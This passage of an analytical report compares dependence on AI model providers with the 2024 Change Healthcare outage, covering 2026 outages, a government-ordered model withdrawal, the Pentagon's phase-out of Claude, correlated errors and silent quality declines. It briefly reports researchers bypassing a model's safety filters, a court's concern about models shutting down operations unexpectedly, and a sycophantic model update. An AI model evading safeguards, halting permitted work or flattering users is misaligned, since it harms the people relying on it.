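| Claude | 13:23 | 15:25, partial recovery | 16:16 |
| Grok | 13:30 | Not published | Shortly after 17:00 |
| ChatGPT and the coding tool Codex | 14:43 | 15:17, OpenAI applied a mitigation | 16:55 |

All three companies had open incidents for about an hour and a half. The worst of the overlap was probably shorter, because OpenAI applied its mitigation after 34 minutes and Claude began to recover soon afterwards.

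*Claude Status · History · Incident #6939* (Pulsetic, 2026), a copy of Anthropic's status page, shows a major incident that lasted 2 hours and 57 minutes. It affected Claude Mythos 5.1 and 5, Fable 5.1 and 5, and Opus 5, 4.8 and 4.6, through the website, the API and Anthropic's coding and office tools. A deployer whose backup was an older Claude model, such as Opus 4.6, would have found it failing too.

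The three-hour September incident was not exceptionally long for Claude. Ten days earlier, several of the same models had problems for 3 hours and 24 minutes, according to Pulsetic's *Claude Status · History · Incident #6633* (2026). The September incident attracted more attention because the obvious alternatives were also failing. Ticong (2026), in *ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, and Gemini Hit by Rare Overlapping Outages*, points out that switching models does little good when several services fail at once.

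Google's Gemini may have been a working alternative. Users complained about Gemini for about half an hour, and some software that uses it reported errors, but Google's service history lists no incident that day.

### What caused the overlap?

No company has published a full explanation of its outage. Anthropic identified the cause of its own within about 15 minutes but described it publicly only as an "infrastructure issue". OpenAI has not explained what caused its outage.

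A shared data centre is the best explanation for the problems at Claude and Grok, which began seven minutes apart. SpaceXAI blamed Grok's failure on an outage at its "Memphis compute center" and apologised to unnamed "compute partners", according to Engadget's *SpaceXAI apologizes for outage that affected Grok and other 'compute partners'*. ITPro had reported in May that Anthropic was renting "all of the compute capacity" at Colossus 1, a SpaceX data centre in Memphis. Claude's users also received "overloaded" errors, according to IsDown's *Elevated errors for multiple models* (2026), as one would expect if Anthropic had lost part of its computing capacity and had to serve everyone with the rest.

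The evidence for this is still circumstantial, because neither company has named Anthropic as an affected partner. If Anthropic rents all of Colossus 1, Grok presumably runs on other machines, so the fault must have affected both sets, perhaps through a shared power supply or network. But if the explanation is right, a deployer that used Grok as its backup for Claude could lose both to a single fault.

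Some early reports blamed Cloudflare, a network company, or Microsoft's cloud. Cornelißen calls this plausible but unproven. It now looks unlikely, because neither company's status page showed a major incident at the time.

ChatGPT's failure needs a separate explanation, since nothing connects OpenAI to the Memphis site. ITPro reports that some users suggested people who could not reach Claude or Grok had moved to ChatGPT and overloaded it. The timing fits, because ChatGPT's trouble began 80 minutes after Claude's and complaints about Gemini rose just after that. But timing is the only public evidence for this theory, and an unrelated fault at OpenAI would look the same from outside.

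If Claude is down 0.6% of the time and ChatGPT 0.36%, and their faults are unrelated, both should be down at once for only about 11 minutes a year. Minor incidents overlap much more often. In January, by IsDown's count, Anthropic had an incident open about 12% of the time and OpenAI about 6%, so chance would produce more than five hours of overlap in a month. The September incidents were closer to outages than to minor incidents, and OpenAI's affected 15 parts of ChatGPT. Coincidence could therefore explain ChatGPT's incident, but it is hard to believe for all three services.

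The outage also drew attention to how insecure a model provider's own supply of computing power can be. Elon Musk described Anthropic's arrangement in Memphis as a 180-day lease that either side could cancel with 90 days' notice, according to The Next Web's *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic*. He added that SpaceX "might need it back at some point". Anthropic also uses data centres from Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which may be why Claude did not stop completely that morning, although many requests failed.

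### What happened to deployers' customers?

The clearest record of downstream harm comes from Cursor, a coding tool that offers Claude models to its customers. Cursor logged a major incident lasting 2 hours and 14 minutes on 3 September and attributed it to "an upstream Anthropic issue", according to Pingoru's *Elevated errors for Anthropic Models* (2026). Some of Cursor's AI agents failed partway through their work. Cursor opened the incident at 14:17 UTC, 51 minutes after Anthropic opened its own, so customers who relied on Cursor's status page learned of the problem late.

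Some users of OpenAI's Codex had to reconnect their phones after the service returned, according to Cornelißen. Change's customers also had work to do after their supplier recovered, though on a far larger scale.

Nobody appears to have published an estimate of what the outage cost deployers, or a documented case in which it harmed a patient or left a bill unpaid. Some harm may have gone unrecorded, because a clinic that wrote its notes by hand for a morning had no reason to report it. But serious consequences have little time to develop in three hours. Cornelißen, who writes for software professionals, doubts that the outage justifies rebuilding anything, and recommends spending an hour working out which tasks would really stop.

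### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026. Fable was a restricted version of a more powerful model, Mythos 5, which Anthropic offered only to about 150 vetted organisations because it could find security flaws. Both models became unavailable on 12 June.

According to eWeek's *Anthropic vs Washington* (2026), the White House called Anthropic at about 1 p.m. Washington time on Friday 12 June and demanded that it disable the models within roughly 90 minutes. The formal order, signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, arrived at 5:21 p.m. ABC News' *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026) reports that Anthropic complained that the order did not specify the national security concerns. Customers had no useful warning because Anthropic had only a few hours.

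The government had used export controls, which restrict the supply of sensitive technology to foreigners. Its order barred all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from accessing Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. American customers were still entitled to use the models, but Anthropic could not check the nationality of everyone who sent a request, so it switched both off for all users. Its older Claude models stayed online because the order did not name them.

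Researchers at Amazon, which is an investor in Anthropic and its main cloud supplier, had reportedly found a way around Fable's safety filters. Amazon's chief executive told the Treasury Secretary about it, and the National Security Agency then confirmed that users could get past the filters. Anthropic replied that the method was narrow and had only led Fable to find existing software flaws, and that rival models could find such flaws without a workaround.

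Access returned in stages. In late June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. On 30 June Anthropic announced that the government had relaxed the controls, and Fable was back worldwide by 1 July (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). The public had been without Fable for almost 19 days, longer than the two weeks in the article's title.

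The customers who complained most were security teams. Two days after the shutdown, more than 100 technology and security executives from companies including Adobe, Zoom and Google wrote to the government asking it to lift the ban, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026). They argued that the order had taken the best models away from the people who defend computer systems. Camille Stewart Gloster, a former White House cybersecurity official, said many companies had been using Mythos to look for vulnerabilities and test their defences, and that the shutdown cut this work short.

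These customers lost an opportunity that may have been valuable, since every week without the tool left some flaws unfound. But none of them said that a product had stopped working or that they could not pay their staff.

The main reason is probably that Fable was only three days old. Companies usually test a new model before rebuilding a product around it. *Total Recall*, a commentary from the technology research firm Forrester, judged that most large organisations had not yet built meaningful connections to Fable and were unlikely to have suffered much. A company that had switched to Fable on 9 June could return to the Claude model it had used the day before, which was still running and familiar to its staff. Mythos is a partial exception, because Anthropic had shown it to a selected group earlier in the year, but most of that group's work with it was still experimental.

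The lack of reported damage from the withdrawal is therefore weak evidence about whether deployers could cope with losing a model they had used for a year, after their prompts, staff and customers had adapted to it. An order covering every Claude model would have been a better test, because it would have removed the fallback as well.

The episode is much better evidence about how much warning customers get and who controls access to the models. Anthropic's computers were working normally throughout, but its engineers could not restore the models, and customers could not use their contracts to get them back. Forrester adds that in a future case the law might prevent a provider from warning its customers, and that a software vendor could lose the model its product is built on in the same way.

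### The Pentagon's attempt to leave Anthropic

The Pentagon provides better evidence about deep dependence. It gave Anthropic a contract worth up to $200 million in July 2025, and Claude became the first AI model approved for its classified networks, according to Capacity's *Replacing Claude could take 18 months, Pentagon users warn* (2026). By early 2026 the military was using Claude in its operations in Iran.

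The Pentagon and Anthropic then disagreed over how the military could use Claude. The Pentagon wanted to use it for "all lawful purposes", but Anthropic refused to allow the mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026). On 27 February, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and the Defense Secretary, Pete Hegseth, declared the company a "supply chain risk". The Pentagon formalized the designation in early March, with six months to phase Claude out, according to Fortune (2026).

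The Pentagon still had access to Claude after the designation. It chose to stop using the models but continued to use them during the transition, so the case shows how long a large organisation expected the change to take, but not what a sudden loss would have done.

| Time | Who gave it | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| More than a month | Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer | The wait before it could start to move its Iran operations off Claude |
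| Three months or longer | Unnamed people familiar with the dispute | The time until classified networks had an equally powerful tool |
| 180 days | Pentagon memos | The deadline for removing all Anthropic products |
| Up to 18 months | Pentagon users | The full replacement of Claude |

Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026) reports Stanley's estimate, and *It would take the Pentagon months to replace Anthropic’s AI tools* reports the estimate of three months. The figures differ partly because they measure different things. The people who gave them also had different motives. An official in charge of the change had reason to sound confident, while staff who liked Claude had reason to make its removal sound difficult.

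The deadline also moved. Hegseth's six months would have ended on 27 August. A memo of 6 March from the Pentagon's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, allowed 180 days, until 2 September. Breaking Defense (2026) found that Davies issued an almost identical memo on 2 April, which restarted the 180 days and moved the date to 29 September. The later memo no longer called Anthropic an unacceptable supply chain risk. A judge had blocked part of the government's campaign a week earlier, which may explain both the new memo and its wording. The delay is therefore not good evidence that the technical work was running late.

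Davies told officials to remove Claude first from the most critical systems, such as those for nuclear weapons and missile defence. But Davies could grant exemptions for mission-critical activities, according to CBS News, and these could last beyond the six-month phase-out. The Pentagon was evidently not sure it could replace Claude everywhere in time. The Star's *Pentagon opens door to exempt Anthropic use beyond 6-month ramp-down, memo says* (2026) quotes a prediction of "a flurry of waiver requests".

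Defence contractors had to comply too. Pentagon officials had 30 days to notify them, and the contractors then had to certify by the final deadline that they no longer used Anthropic's products in their work for the department. Some might struggle to prove that their software contained no open-source code from Anthropic. A company that must remove a supplier completely has to trace every indirect use of it, which it wouldn't need to do just to keep its product working.

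The Pentagon found a willing replacement for Claude more quickly than it could install one. OpenAI initially accepted the Pentagon's demand for flexibility, then hastily added limits on surveillance after a backlash, according to Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*. Staff still had to reconfigure the data they fed into the model, and classified networks accept only approved software.

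Much of this delay is specific to the military. An ordinary company can open an account with a second model provider in minutes, and most have no classified networks. A hospital would probably fall between the two, because it has to check privacy and safety before it sends patients' records to a new supplier. The Pentagon's 180 days are close to the six months or more that most executives in IBM's survey expected such a move to take. This agreement is some evidence for the estimate, since the Pentagon was planning a real removal and IBM's respondents were answering a hypothetical question. But both figures are expectations, and it is unclear whether the Pentagon had removed Claude everywhere by 29 September.

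### Where the court cases stand

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two different laws, so Anthropic had to challenge the designations in two courts, which reached opposite results.

Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco temporarily blocked the wider government ban on 26 March. In late August she struck down one of the designations, ruling that neither the Constitution nor the law behind the designation allowed the government to punish Anthropic mainly for its criticism, according to Michigan Public's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026). She also blocked Hegseth's order barring military contractors from doing any business with Anthropic.

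An appeals court in Washington refused on 8 April to pause the other designation, although it accepted that Anthropic would probably suffer some irreparable harm, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026). On 25 September the court upheld that designation by two votes to one. Anthropic said it was considering asking the full court to review the decision, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

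After the September ruling, the practical situation was much as MeriTalk had described it in April. Anthropic could not work on Pentagon contracts, but other federal agencies could use Claude, and so could defence contractors for work unrelated to the Pentagon. A contractor with both Pentagon and other customers might therefore need either two model providers or a single one that the Pentagon accepted.

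The majority's reason in September applies well beyond the military. Judge Gregory Katsas took seriously the prospect of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing military operations to fail. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had said in March that the company's two exceptions concerned broad areas of use and gave it no part in operational decisions. The judges held that the Pentagon could reasonably refuse to depend on a supplier that might let such a shutdown happen, though they did not find that Claude had ever done this.

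## Is Change Healthcare a sound precedent for the loss of a model provider?

The Change Healthcare outage is a good guide to which organisations would suffer if a large model provider went down for weeks, but a much weaker guide to how likely such an outage is or how quickly the harm would build up.

### A careful comparison with finance

A brief from the Office of Financial Research, which gives its authors' own views, makes a similar comparison between clearinghouses like Change and financial market utilities, the companies that clear and settle payments and trades for everyone else. The brief matches settling trades with processing claims, supplying ready cash with paying care providers faster, reporting to regulators with checking the format of claims, and checking credit with checking insurance.

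Some of these matches are better than others. A credit check and an insurance check both establish whether someone can pay before the other side commits. Settling a trade and processing a claim are less alike. The payer decides what to pay on a claim, although the brief describes clearinghouses as adjudicating claims.

The brief also describes two differences between finance and health care. A failed financial firm can bring down others, which rarely happens when a medical practice fails, and large hospitals hold months of cash that financial firms don't have. Both differences would make a long outage worse in finance than it was in health care. Most of the brief's lessons therefore rest on what the two sectors share, such as a dominant supplier that customers can't replace quickly.

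The same method gives a mixed result for AI. A model provider performs none of the four functions. It sells work such as reading, drafting and summarising, which a deployer could otherwise give to its staff or to another model. But like Change, it is one supplier with many customers, so lessons about who depends on whom should apply to AI better than lessons about payments.

### The comparison, feature by feature

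| Feature | Change Healthcare in 2024 | A large model provider in late 2026 | How close is the match? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market share | About half of US medical claims | About 56% of large companies' spending on models, in one survey, but the leader can change within two years | Close, for now |
| Exclusivity | Exclusive terms with more than a third of clients | Many businesses pay several model providers, though often for different tasks | Weak |
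| Ease of switching | 60 to 90 days for a new connection, by an executive's estimate | Minutes to open an account, but months to move core systems, by executives' estimates | Partial |
| Length of outage | About a month for the largest claims systems, nine months for the whole service | Usually hours, but almost 19 days for Fable 5 | Weak for technical faults, closer for attacks and government orders |
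| Manual fallback | Paper claims and telephone calls | Staff can do most of the work, if the organisation still employs enough of them | Fairly close |
| Cash dependence | Many care providers lost most of their income | Claims still reach payers, though slower work may delay them | Weak |
| Indirect dependence | Payers, billing firms and software vendors passed the outage on | Software vendors and contractors can pass it on | Close |
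| Visibility of the failure | Obvious, because claims stopped | Outages are obvious, but worse answers can go unnoticed for weeks | Weak |

Exclusive contracts and slow switching deserve more weight in this comparison than market share, the similarity people mention most often. A large market share does little harm if customers can leave in an hour. Change's customers lost income for weeks because exclusive contracts and slow switching kept them from leaving quickly.

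### Who has to agree to a switch?

Substitutability is how quickly and fully a customer can replace a lost supplier. Change had low substitutability partly because a clearinghouse has to connect medical practices and other providers to insurers. A practice that signed up with a rival in March 2024 still needed its patients' insurers to accept claims through that rival, and some insurers couldn't or wouldn't.

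A deployer can usually switch models without anyone else's consent. An insurer that receives an appeal letter, for example, has no reason to care which model drafted it. The main exception is a deployer that buys a finished product, because the software vendor decides when to switch.

A hospital that loses its AI model can also use a weaker one for a week and have its doctors correct more of the drafts, whereas a claim either reaches the payer or it doesn't. This makes an emergency switch easier for AI than it was for claims, provided that someone still checks the work. A weaker model is harder to substitute in an agent that acts without a human check, because one bad step can spoil those that follow.

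The Office of Financial Research notes that using several vendors may be impractical where their systems don't work together. Incompatibility was a serious obstacle in 2024. It is a smaller one for models that take in and return ordinary text, although switching between them still requires adjusting prompts and agents.

### Could an AI outage stop the money?

Most AI tools in a hospital help staff prepare bills, so losing them would slow the hospital's income without stopping it. Insurers' reliance on AI is a more direct threat to that income. Blier-Wong warns that if a model became unavailable, insurers that use it to interpret claim documents might be unable to process claims, which would delay payments at several insurers at once. Even a medical practice that used no AI could then be paid late.

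The harm to such a practice would depend on how many of its payers had the same problem. For example, a hypothetical practice takes in $10,000 a day, spends $9,000 and has $90,000 in reserve. One insurer, which supplies 30% of its income, loses its model and pays 60% of its claims late. The practice is then short by $800 a day, and its reserve lasts 112 days. If every payer paid 60% of its claims late, the practice would be short by $5,000 a day and its reserve would last 18 days.

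The second result is close to what badly affected practices faced in 2024. The 60% figure is deliberately high, though, because payers' ordinary software already decides many claims in milliseconds without a person or a language model reading documents. An AI outage would threaten care providers' cash as much as the Change attack did only if many payers came to rely on the same model for most of their claims and kept too few staff to do its work.

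### CrowdStrike: a broad outage that was mostly short

A fault at a shared supplier can disrupt a third of hospitals and still be largely over the same day. On 19 July 2024, five months after the attack on Change, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update to Falcon, its software for detecting attacks on large organisations' computers, and Windows machines that installed it crashed. *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage* (Tully, Rao and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect on American hospitals by checking every few hours whether their internet-facing systems still responded.

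Of the 2,232 hospitals with usable data, 759 (34%) had disruptions. About 58% recovered within six hours, and only about 8% took more than 48 hours. The paper describes the recovery figures as shares of services, but the counts fit the 553 hospitals whose disruptions the researchers found by scanning blocks of internet addresses.

The figures are approximate. The study counted a hospital as disrupted when unusually few of its addresses responded, which would happen to some hospitals on an ordinary day. It also covered mainly hospitals that use Epic's records software, and could not show whether clinicians had found workarounds. But the study's separate test of the connections through which other software reads patient records gave a similar recovery time, with a median outage of 5.1 hours.

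CrowdStrike's customers recovered quickly even though staff had to repair each computer by hand. The company knew what had gone wrong, and nobody had to wonder whether a criminal was still inside the network. A hospital forced onto its emergency procedures by a successful cyberattack stays on them for more than 24 days on average, according to *Resilience in the Face of Disruption*, a commentary on the CrowdStrike incident.

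The cause of an outage is therefore a better guide to its length than the number of customers. Ordinary AI outages have mostly resembled CrowdStrike's, because engineers could find the fault and fix it. A model provider would be offline for weeks only if something prevented a simple repair, such as intruders it couldn't be sure it had removed, or a government order like the one that took Fable 5 offline. Change is the better precedent for those cases.

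Short outages can still be dangerous. Tully and colleagues judged that 239 of the 1,098 disrupted services they examined bore directly on patient care, including fetal monitoring and access to scans. The harm from the Change outage grew with each week that providers went unpaid, but a doctor who can't see a scan has a problem within minutes. A hospital that uses AI for billing should plan for a long outage like Change's, while one that relies on it for urgent decisions is at greater risk from a short one like CrowdStrike's.

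### The case for the precedent

Few people recognised how much depended on Change until it stopped. The government objected to the 2022 merger over competition and data, and Change's executives testified that customers could easily leave. The Office of Financial Research gives three examples from finance of companies that turned out to be more important than the industry had understood. Over about a year, cyberattacks forced ICBC Financial Services, EquiLend and Ongoing Operations offline, and their customers lost service for days to weeks.

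Executives may be misjudging their model providers in the same way. In the Zapier survey, most expected to switch providers quickly, but most of those who had tried ran into trouble. The short outages so far were mostly technical faults, so we can infer little from them about how long a model provider would need to recover from a serious attack.

Organisations are also likely to become more dependent on AI as they cut the staff who could do the work by hand. Even if the comparison with Change Healthcare looks weak in 2026, it could be much closer a few years later without the model providers growing any larger.

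These are good reasons to prepare, but they don't show that a long AI outage is likely. People study the suppliers whose failures caused trouble and hear little about those that never failed or that customers easily replaced. The three financial cases also ended fairly well. Customers used their continuity plans, and the office concludes that none of the attacks caused a major outage at a true single point of failure. An attack on an important supplier can evidently do far less damage than the one on Change.

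### The case against it

An AI model is easier to replace than a network like Change's. A deployer can switch to a rival model, return to an older one, or run a downloadable model on computers it controls. A hospital could not have kept a backup copy of Change, because it needed Change's connections to thousands of payers.

The two kinds of failure also cause harm differently. Practices suffered in 2024 because they went weeks without most of their income. If an AI tool fails for an afternoon, doctors write their own notes and the clinic still gets paid. There was no public report of a company being unable to pay its staff even when Fable 5 was lost for almost 19 days. On this view, it is wrong to call a model provider "the next Change" because its customers can manage without it, even if there are many of them.

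That is probably true of most deployers today, but national averages looked reassuring for Change too. Payers with managed gateways accounted for only about 3% of US claims, yet practices that billed them still lost their electronic route. Nobody appears to have counted the deployers most at risk from losing a model provider, which are those that have cut the staff who used to do the work or whose vendor has no second model.

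Fable 5 is also a weak test, because customers had barely begun to rely on it. An easy switch helps only if the replacement has capacity for the extra demand and doesn't have the same fault.

### Could the other model providers take on the work?

If a model provider fails, the others can absorb its work only to the extent that they have unused computing capacity. Let the failed company's share of all AI work be *s*, and let *u* be the utilisation of the others, meaning the fraction of their capacity already in use. If all AI work adds up to 1, the others were carrying 1 − *s* of it, so their full capacity is (1 − *s*)/*u* and the unused part is (1 − *s*)(1 − *u*)/*u*. Dividing this by the displaced work, *s*, gives the fraction they can take on:

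(1 − *s*)(1 − *u*) / (*us*), up to a maximum of 1.

If the failed provider handled 40% of all work and the others are at 80% utilisation, the others have room for another 15% of all work, which is 37.5% of the displaced work. At 60% utilisation, they can take on all of it. In general, they can absorb all the displaced work as long as their utilisation is no higher than 1 − *s*, where *s* is the failed provider's share of all work.

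| Failed company's share of all work | Others at 60% utilisation | Others at 80% | Others at 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | All | All | 44% |
| 40% | All | 37.5% | 17% |
| 60% | 44% | 17% | 7% |

These inputs are illustrative, and no model provider appears to publish its utilisation. Menlo Ventures' estimate that Anthropic had a 32% share in mid-2025 gives a rough benchmark. If Anthropic had failed then, the other providers would have needed to be running at 68% of capacity or less to absorb all its work.

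The outages of 3 September 2026 are the closest thing to a real test, but it is unclear what they show. *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Went Down at the Same Time* (2026), a post on The AI Downside, a blog critical of AI, suggests that displaced users may have made the problems worse. If so, OpenAI lacked the capacity to serve even some of them, but nobody has confirmed that displaced users contributed.

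Average utilisation would be a misleading guide to spare capacity even if companies published it. Businesses use AI much less at weekends, so other providers would have plenty of room on a Sunday and perhaps very little on a weekday morning, when most deployers need the service. Providers would probably also serve their existing customers first, leaving new customers to share what remained.

Smaller models would also ease the shortage, and Trout and colleagues mention them as a standard way to cope with heavy load. If each displaced request used half as much computing power, the 37.5% in the example would become 75%. According to The AI Downside, Anthropic's Sonnet model kept working on 3 September while its larger Opus models returned errors, so some deployers could have switched to Sonnet without changing providers. If a court order or a bankruptcy stopped a model provider, its chips would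 still work, and another company could eventually rent them to run its own models, though probably not in the first few days.

In 2024, clearinghouses were probably limited by staff, who had to set up thousands of new connections and register care providers with payers. With about half of all claims displaced, the formula implies that Change's rivals needed to be running at 50% of capacity or less, but passing on a claim takes very little computing power. AI providers facing a surge of new customers would be more likely to run short of chips.

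### Why more deployers don't spread the risk

With enough independent deployers, the number that fail on any day is small and easy to predict. When deployers share a model provider, that number can no longer be counted on to be small or predictable, even if there are more of them.

Suppose that each of *N* deployers fails on a given day with probability *p*. Let *r* be the correlation between any two of them, which is 0 if their failures are unrelated and 1 if they always fail together. The variance of the share that fails, a measure of how widely that share swings from day to day, is:

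*p*(1 − *p*)[*r* + (1 − *r*)/*N*].

The formula comes from adding up how much each deployer varies by itself and how much each pair varies together. As *N* grows, the second term in the brackets shrinks towards zero, but *r* stays the same. The variance therefore never falls below *rp*(1 − *p*), however many deployers there are.

If 10,000 clinics each lose their AI tool on 1% of days, an average of 100 clinics are without it each day. If their failures are unrelated, the standard deviation is about 10 clinics, so the daily number will almost always be between 70 and 130.

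If *r* is 0.4 instead, the average is still 100 clinics, but the standard deviation rises to about 630. This would happen if all the clinics shared a model provider that was down on 0.4% of days, and each clinic also had its own faults on about 0.6% of days. About 60 clinics would lose the tool on most days, and all 10,000 would lose it on about three days every two years. If there were 20,000 clinics, all of them would still lose the tool on those days.

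In the preliminary paper *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, Nagaraj and Lee (2026), who work in the Federal Reserve system, prove a related result about the worst days. When a shock is shared, the average harm across a chosen fraction of the worst outcomes stays above the ordinary average, even in an infinitely large group. In the clinic example, an average of about 40% of clinics would be without the tool across the worst 1% of days, compared with only about 1.3% if failures were unrelated.

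They also consider AI agents that react to one another. If each agent passes on half of the average harm among the others, a shared shock does twice as much damage. But when there is no shared shock and agents always react to the same degree, their reactions raise the average harm in a large group without making it less predictable. The shared model is therefore the main concern, although deployers rushing to the same backup could make its failure worse.

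Nagaraj and Lee conclude that only reducing common dependence beforehand, not monitoring, can remove the shared part of the risk. For outages, a tested backup at another model provider reduces that dependence and lowers *r* without requiring anyone to give up their preferred model. But if all 10,000 clinics chose the same backup and it lacked the capacity to serve them, *r* would hardly change.

### When a model stays online but its answers get worse

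A model can keep responding at its usual speed while its answers get worse for many deployers at once. Nothing like this happened at Change, where practices could see that their claims had stopped.

Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes a decline in quality from 4 March to 20 April 2026 that had three separate causes. First, the company reduced how long its coding tool reasoned by default, to make it faster. Later, a bug made the tool repeatedly discard its earlier reasoning, which made it forgetful. Finally, an instruction to write shorter answers made its code worse.

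Users noticed the decline before Anthropic could confirm it. The company began to investigate in early March, but could not at first distinguish the complaints from normal variation, and its own tests did not reproduce the problems. The bug had passed human and automated reviews, and the company took more than a week to find its cause. The decline affected Anthropic's own coding and office tools and its kit for building agents, but not the API, so vendors who had built directly on the API were not affected.

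An earlier decline affected the models' own responses. Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025) reports that a bug lowered the quality of a small percentage of Claude Sonnet 4's responses from 5 August to 4 September 2025, and that a second bug overlapped with it. The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop* adds that the company admitted it had taken too long to notice the problems.

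Providers sometimes change a model's behavior deliberately. In 2025 OpenAI made GPT-4o more agreeable, then reversed the update a week later because many users found it sycophantic, according to Trout and colleagues. Blier-Wong points out that a company can also change how much computing power a model spends on reasoning without changing the version name that customers see. The service may then be worse than a deployer's earlier tests indicated.

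A small decline in accuracy is hard to detect. If a hospital codes 1,000 patient charts a day with AI and the error rate rises from 2% to 5%, staff who check 100 charts should find about five errors instead of two. But even at the old rate, about one sample in 20 would contain five or more errors. If the decline lasted 34 working days, as the one in spring 2026 did, about 1,000 extra errors would be scattered among 34,000 charts. Ten coders who each checked 60 charts a day would need more than 11 weeks to go through them all.

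Failover, which means moving work to a backup when the main supplier fails, would not help here if it depended on error messages or missing replies, because a bad answer produces neither. The model provider's notices may not make the problem clear either. When OpenAI posted the notice *6.1 Sol Degraded Model Performance* (2026) on 27 October, its first update said only that it was investigating "a potential issue". A deployer could not have known from this whether to expect delays, errors or worse answers.

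A second model from another company can expose a sudden decline in the first, because a bug in Anthropic's systems should not affect OpenAI's answers. It is less useful for catching mistakes that both models have always made. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models' answers to multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, against the 33% expected from random guessing. More accurate models had more errors in common, even when different companies had built them.

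*Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (Begin, Gho and colleagues, 2026) provides measured values for *r*, though for wrong answers rather than outages. The correlation between errors was 0.68 among copies of the same model and 0.40 between different models. With a correlation of about 0.7, ten copies carried only as much independent information as 1.4 forecasters, and using 40 copies instead of five barely improved this. The study tested small models on questions that play on common misconceptions, so frontier models doing office work may behave differently. Still, the results match the formula's prediction that adding copies hardly helps and mixing models helps only partly.

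How alarming these correlations are depends on the baseline they are compared with. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) argues that any measure of excessive agreement depends on an assumption about what independent answers would look like, and on which models and questions the researchers include. Some questions are harder than others, and some wrong answers are more plausible, so models that had nothing in common would still share some errors. Random guessing is therefore too low a baseline, and the 60% overstates how much of the agreement comes from the way companies build their models.

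Kim and colleagues' hiring experiment has a similar weakness, but it shows how shared errors could harm people. They simulated employers that each used an AI model to rank applicants and interviewed the top quarter. When 20 employers each picked a model at random, about 20% of applicants got no interviews, compared with about 0.3% if the employers had chosen applicants independently. Some of those applicants were presumably weak candidates whom human recruiters would also have rejected. But a good candidate whom the models misjudged would have had far fewer independent chances at an interview than there were employers.

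In *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2026) count such cases as systemic even when every service stays online. They distinguish errors that spread because many organisations use one model from errors that separate models share, perhaps because those models were trained on similar data. They also argue that the combined harm can exceed the sum of the individual mistakes. For example, a patient whose insurer wrongly refuses to cover treatment can normally ask for an outside review, but that would offer little protection if the reviewer relied on a model that makes the same mistake.

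Blier-Wong gives an insurance example in which a language model mistakes a threat of legal action for a lawsuit already filed. Several insurers using that model could then misjudge their costs at the same time, and a fallback from a different vendor might have the same defect. The insurers would not all lose the same amount, because each has its own customers and calculations.

A shared model makes repairs faster. Once its developer corrects the defect, every insurer can get the fix by adopting the new version, whereas Change's customers had to reconnect one by one. But the new version does not correct the estimates, notes and billing codes that the old one already produced, so each organisation has to find and fix those itself.

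## What would have prevented or shortened the Change Healthcare outage?

A second login check on one portal would probably have stopped the attack on Change, and a clean standby system would have shortened the outage. Only Change and its owner could have provided these. Hospitals and medical practices could not have prevented the attack through contingency planning. Many could not have rerouted their claims however well they had planned, because some of their payers took claims only through Change.

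| Aim | Safeguard | Who had to act | Would it have worked? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the attacker out | Multi-factor authentication | Change and UnitedHealth | Very probably, against a stolen password |
| Limit the spread | Monitoring and network segmentation | Change and UnitedHealth | Plausibly, but key facts are still missing |
| Restore service sooner | Isolated and rehearsed backups | Change and UnitedHealth | Yes, if there were clean machines to load them onto |
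| Restore service sooner | Standby clearing system | UnitedHealth | Yes, if it was separate and payers were connected to it |
| Keep customers working | Second connected clearinghouse | Care providers | Only for payers that accepted claims through it |
| Keep customers working | Open payer connections | Payers and clearinghouses | Yes, for customers that also had a second route |
| Keep customers working | Cash reserves and pre-arranged credit | Care providers and their banks | Yes, for a limited time |

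### Keeping the attacker out

The criminals got in with a stolen password, which would not have been enough on its own if the login had required multi-factor authentication. Senator Wyden told the health department, in a letter published by the Senate Finance Committee, that multi-factor authentication would have prevented the attack. That claim is slightly too strong, because criminals can sometimes trick an employee into giving up the second proof of identity too.

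But these criminals may not have been especially determined to attack Change. Nebraska alleges that the password appeared in a group chat on 11 February, according to Lancaster County District Court's *Order on Motion to Dismiss* (2025). By Witty's account, the break-in came the next day. Someone who finds a password that way will often try another company if the password doesn't work. If the date is right, searching criminal forums for leaked passwords would have given Change only about a day to react.

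Change already had a rule that should have protected the portal. UnitedHealth Group told senators in its *Responses to Questions for the Record for Andrew Witty* that its own policies and Change's both required multi-factor authentication on external-facing applications. But Witty told a House committee that some older systems might have other security controls instead. Wyden, in a letter to two regulators published by the Senate Finance Committee (2024), took this to mean that UnitedHealth had waived its policy for old servers. Whether the company exempted the portal or overlooked it, someone also needed to test compliance by listing every portal that outsiders could reach and trying to log in to each with only a password.

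### Limiting the spread inside Change

The intruders entered Change's systems on 12 February, copied data between 17 and 20 February, and encrypted the systems on 21 February. Change could have prevented both the theft and the outage by finding and removing them by 16 February. Removing them as late as 20 February could still have prevented the outage.

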